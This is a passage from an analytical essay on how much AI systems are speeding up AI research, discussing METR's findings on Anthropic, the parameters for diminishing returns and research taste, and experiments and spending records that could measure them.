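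At least one of these assumptions or estimates must be wrong. β could be lower than 0.315, which would fit METR's failure to find strong diminishing returns. The ceiling on gains from coding labour could be higher than the 15-fold that Lifland assumes. Experiment compute or spending on data could have grown faster than usual, in which case METR has credited AI with too much of the speed-up. AI could already be improving the choice and interpretation of experiments. Or the speed-up on benchmarks could overstate the speed-up in software efficiency.

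Only the fourth possibility bears on m, and the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are still rare. An assistant can improve a person's judgement, for example by pointing out a flaw in an experiment before it runs. But companies mostly report counts of code, tasks and hours, and the direct tests of judgement have not yet produced a rate of improvement.

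To estimate β, we would need to know how much research effort grew. If Anthropic's software efficiency rose a hundredfold over the year while the growth rate of that efficiency doubled, a 4-fold rise in effort would mean a β of 0.15, and a 20-fold rise would mean 0.5. Outsiders can't narrow this range, but METR may be able to, because it saw figures for staff, training compute, spending on AI agents and algorithmic efficiency.

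A doubled pace is thus compatible with m above or below β, but it counts against the lowest estimates of uplift, at least for Anthropic in late 2026. Anyone who uses an uplift of 1.04 for a leading company has to attribute the acceleration entirely to other causes, and METR has ruled out the most obvious one.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The randomized trial that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would show how throughput depends on labour and chips. A company could extend it to estimate both exponents. It could estimate m by holding the budget and the coding model fixed and changing only the model that chooses and interprets the experiments. If a newer model in that role, with ten times the effective compute, achieves 1.8 times the progress, m is log₁₀ 1.8, or about 0.26.

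Changing the starting point would give an estimate of β. Suppose the same agents, with the same budget, improve the company's software by 20% when they start from an old version and by 10% when they start from the current one. If the current version is ten times as efficient, β is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. If the agents have read about the improvements that came after the old version, they will find those problems too easy and the estimate of β will be too high. A model whose training data ends before the old version would avoid this, but it would be a weaker agent.

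Such experiments take little compute at small scale but a lot near the size of a leading model, where the results matter most. A company could run hundreds of small ones and a few large ones to see whether the exponents change with size.

Records of spending would help outsiders more quickly. Outsiders need to know what shares go to staff, experiments and the chips that run AI workers, and how fast each input grows. Suppose the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, and over some period staff double, experiment compute triples and AI labour grows tenfold. Weighted by those shares, inputs other than taste rose fourfold. If software efficiency rose tenfold and its growth rate doubled, a β of 0.315 implies no change in taste, while a β of 0.6 implies that taste doubled. Distinguishing between these cases requires an experimental estimate of β as well as the spending shares. The shares are reliable weights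 only over short periods, because a scarce input becomes more important as the others grow.

A company could track taste directly by having its models and its researchers record, before each large experiment, which option they would choose and what result they expect. It could then score both against the outcomes. Repeating this with every new model would show how fast the models' taste is improving. Companies already run these experiments, so the extra work is mostly record-keeping, but they would also have to run some of the rejected options to learn whether rejecting them was right.

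A company's measured software progress also depends on the size of the training runs it uses for the comparison, since some methods help mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this distorts the figures only slightly if a company compares each new method with the last one every few months, at the size it currently uses. Davidson guesses that companies do this, and asks them to publish the data. Efficiency gains for each major method at several sizes, along with adoption dates, would show how much of the 2026 acceleration would remain if the number of chips stopped growing.
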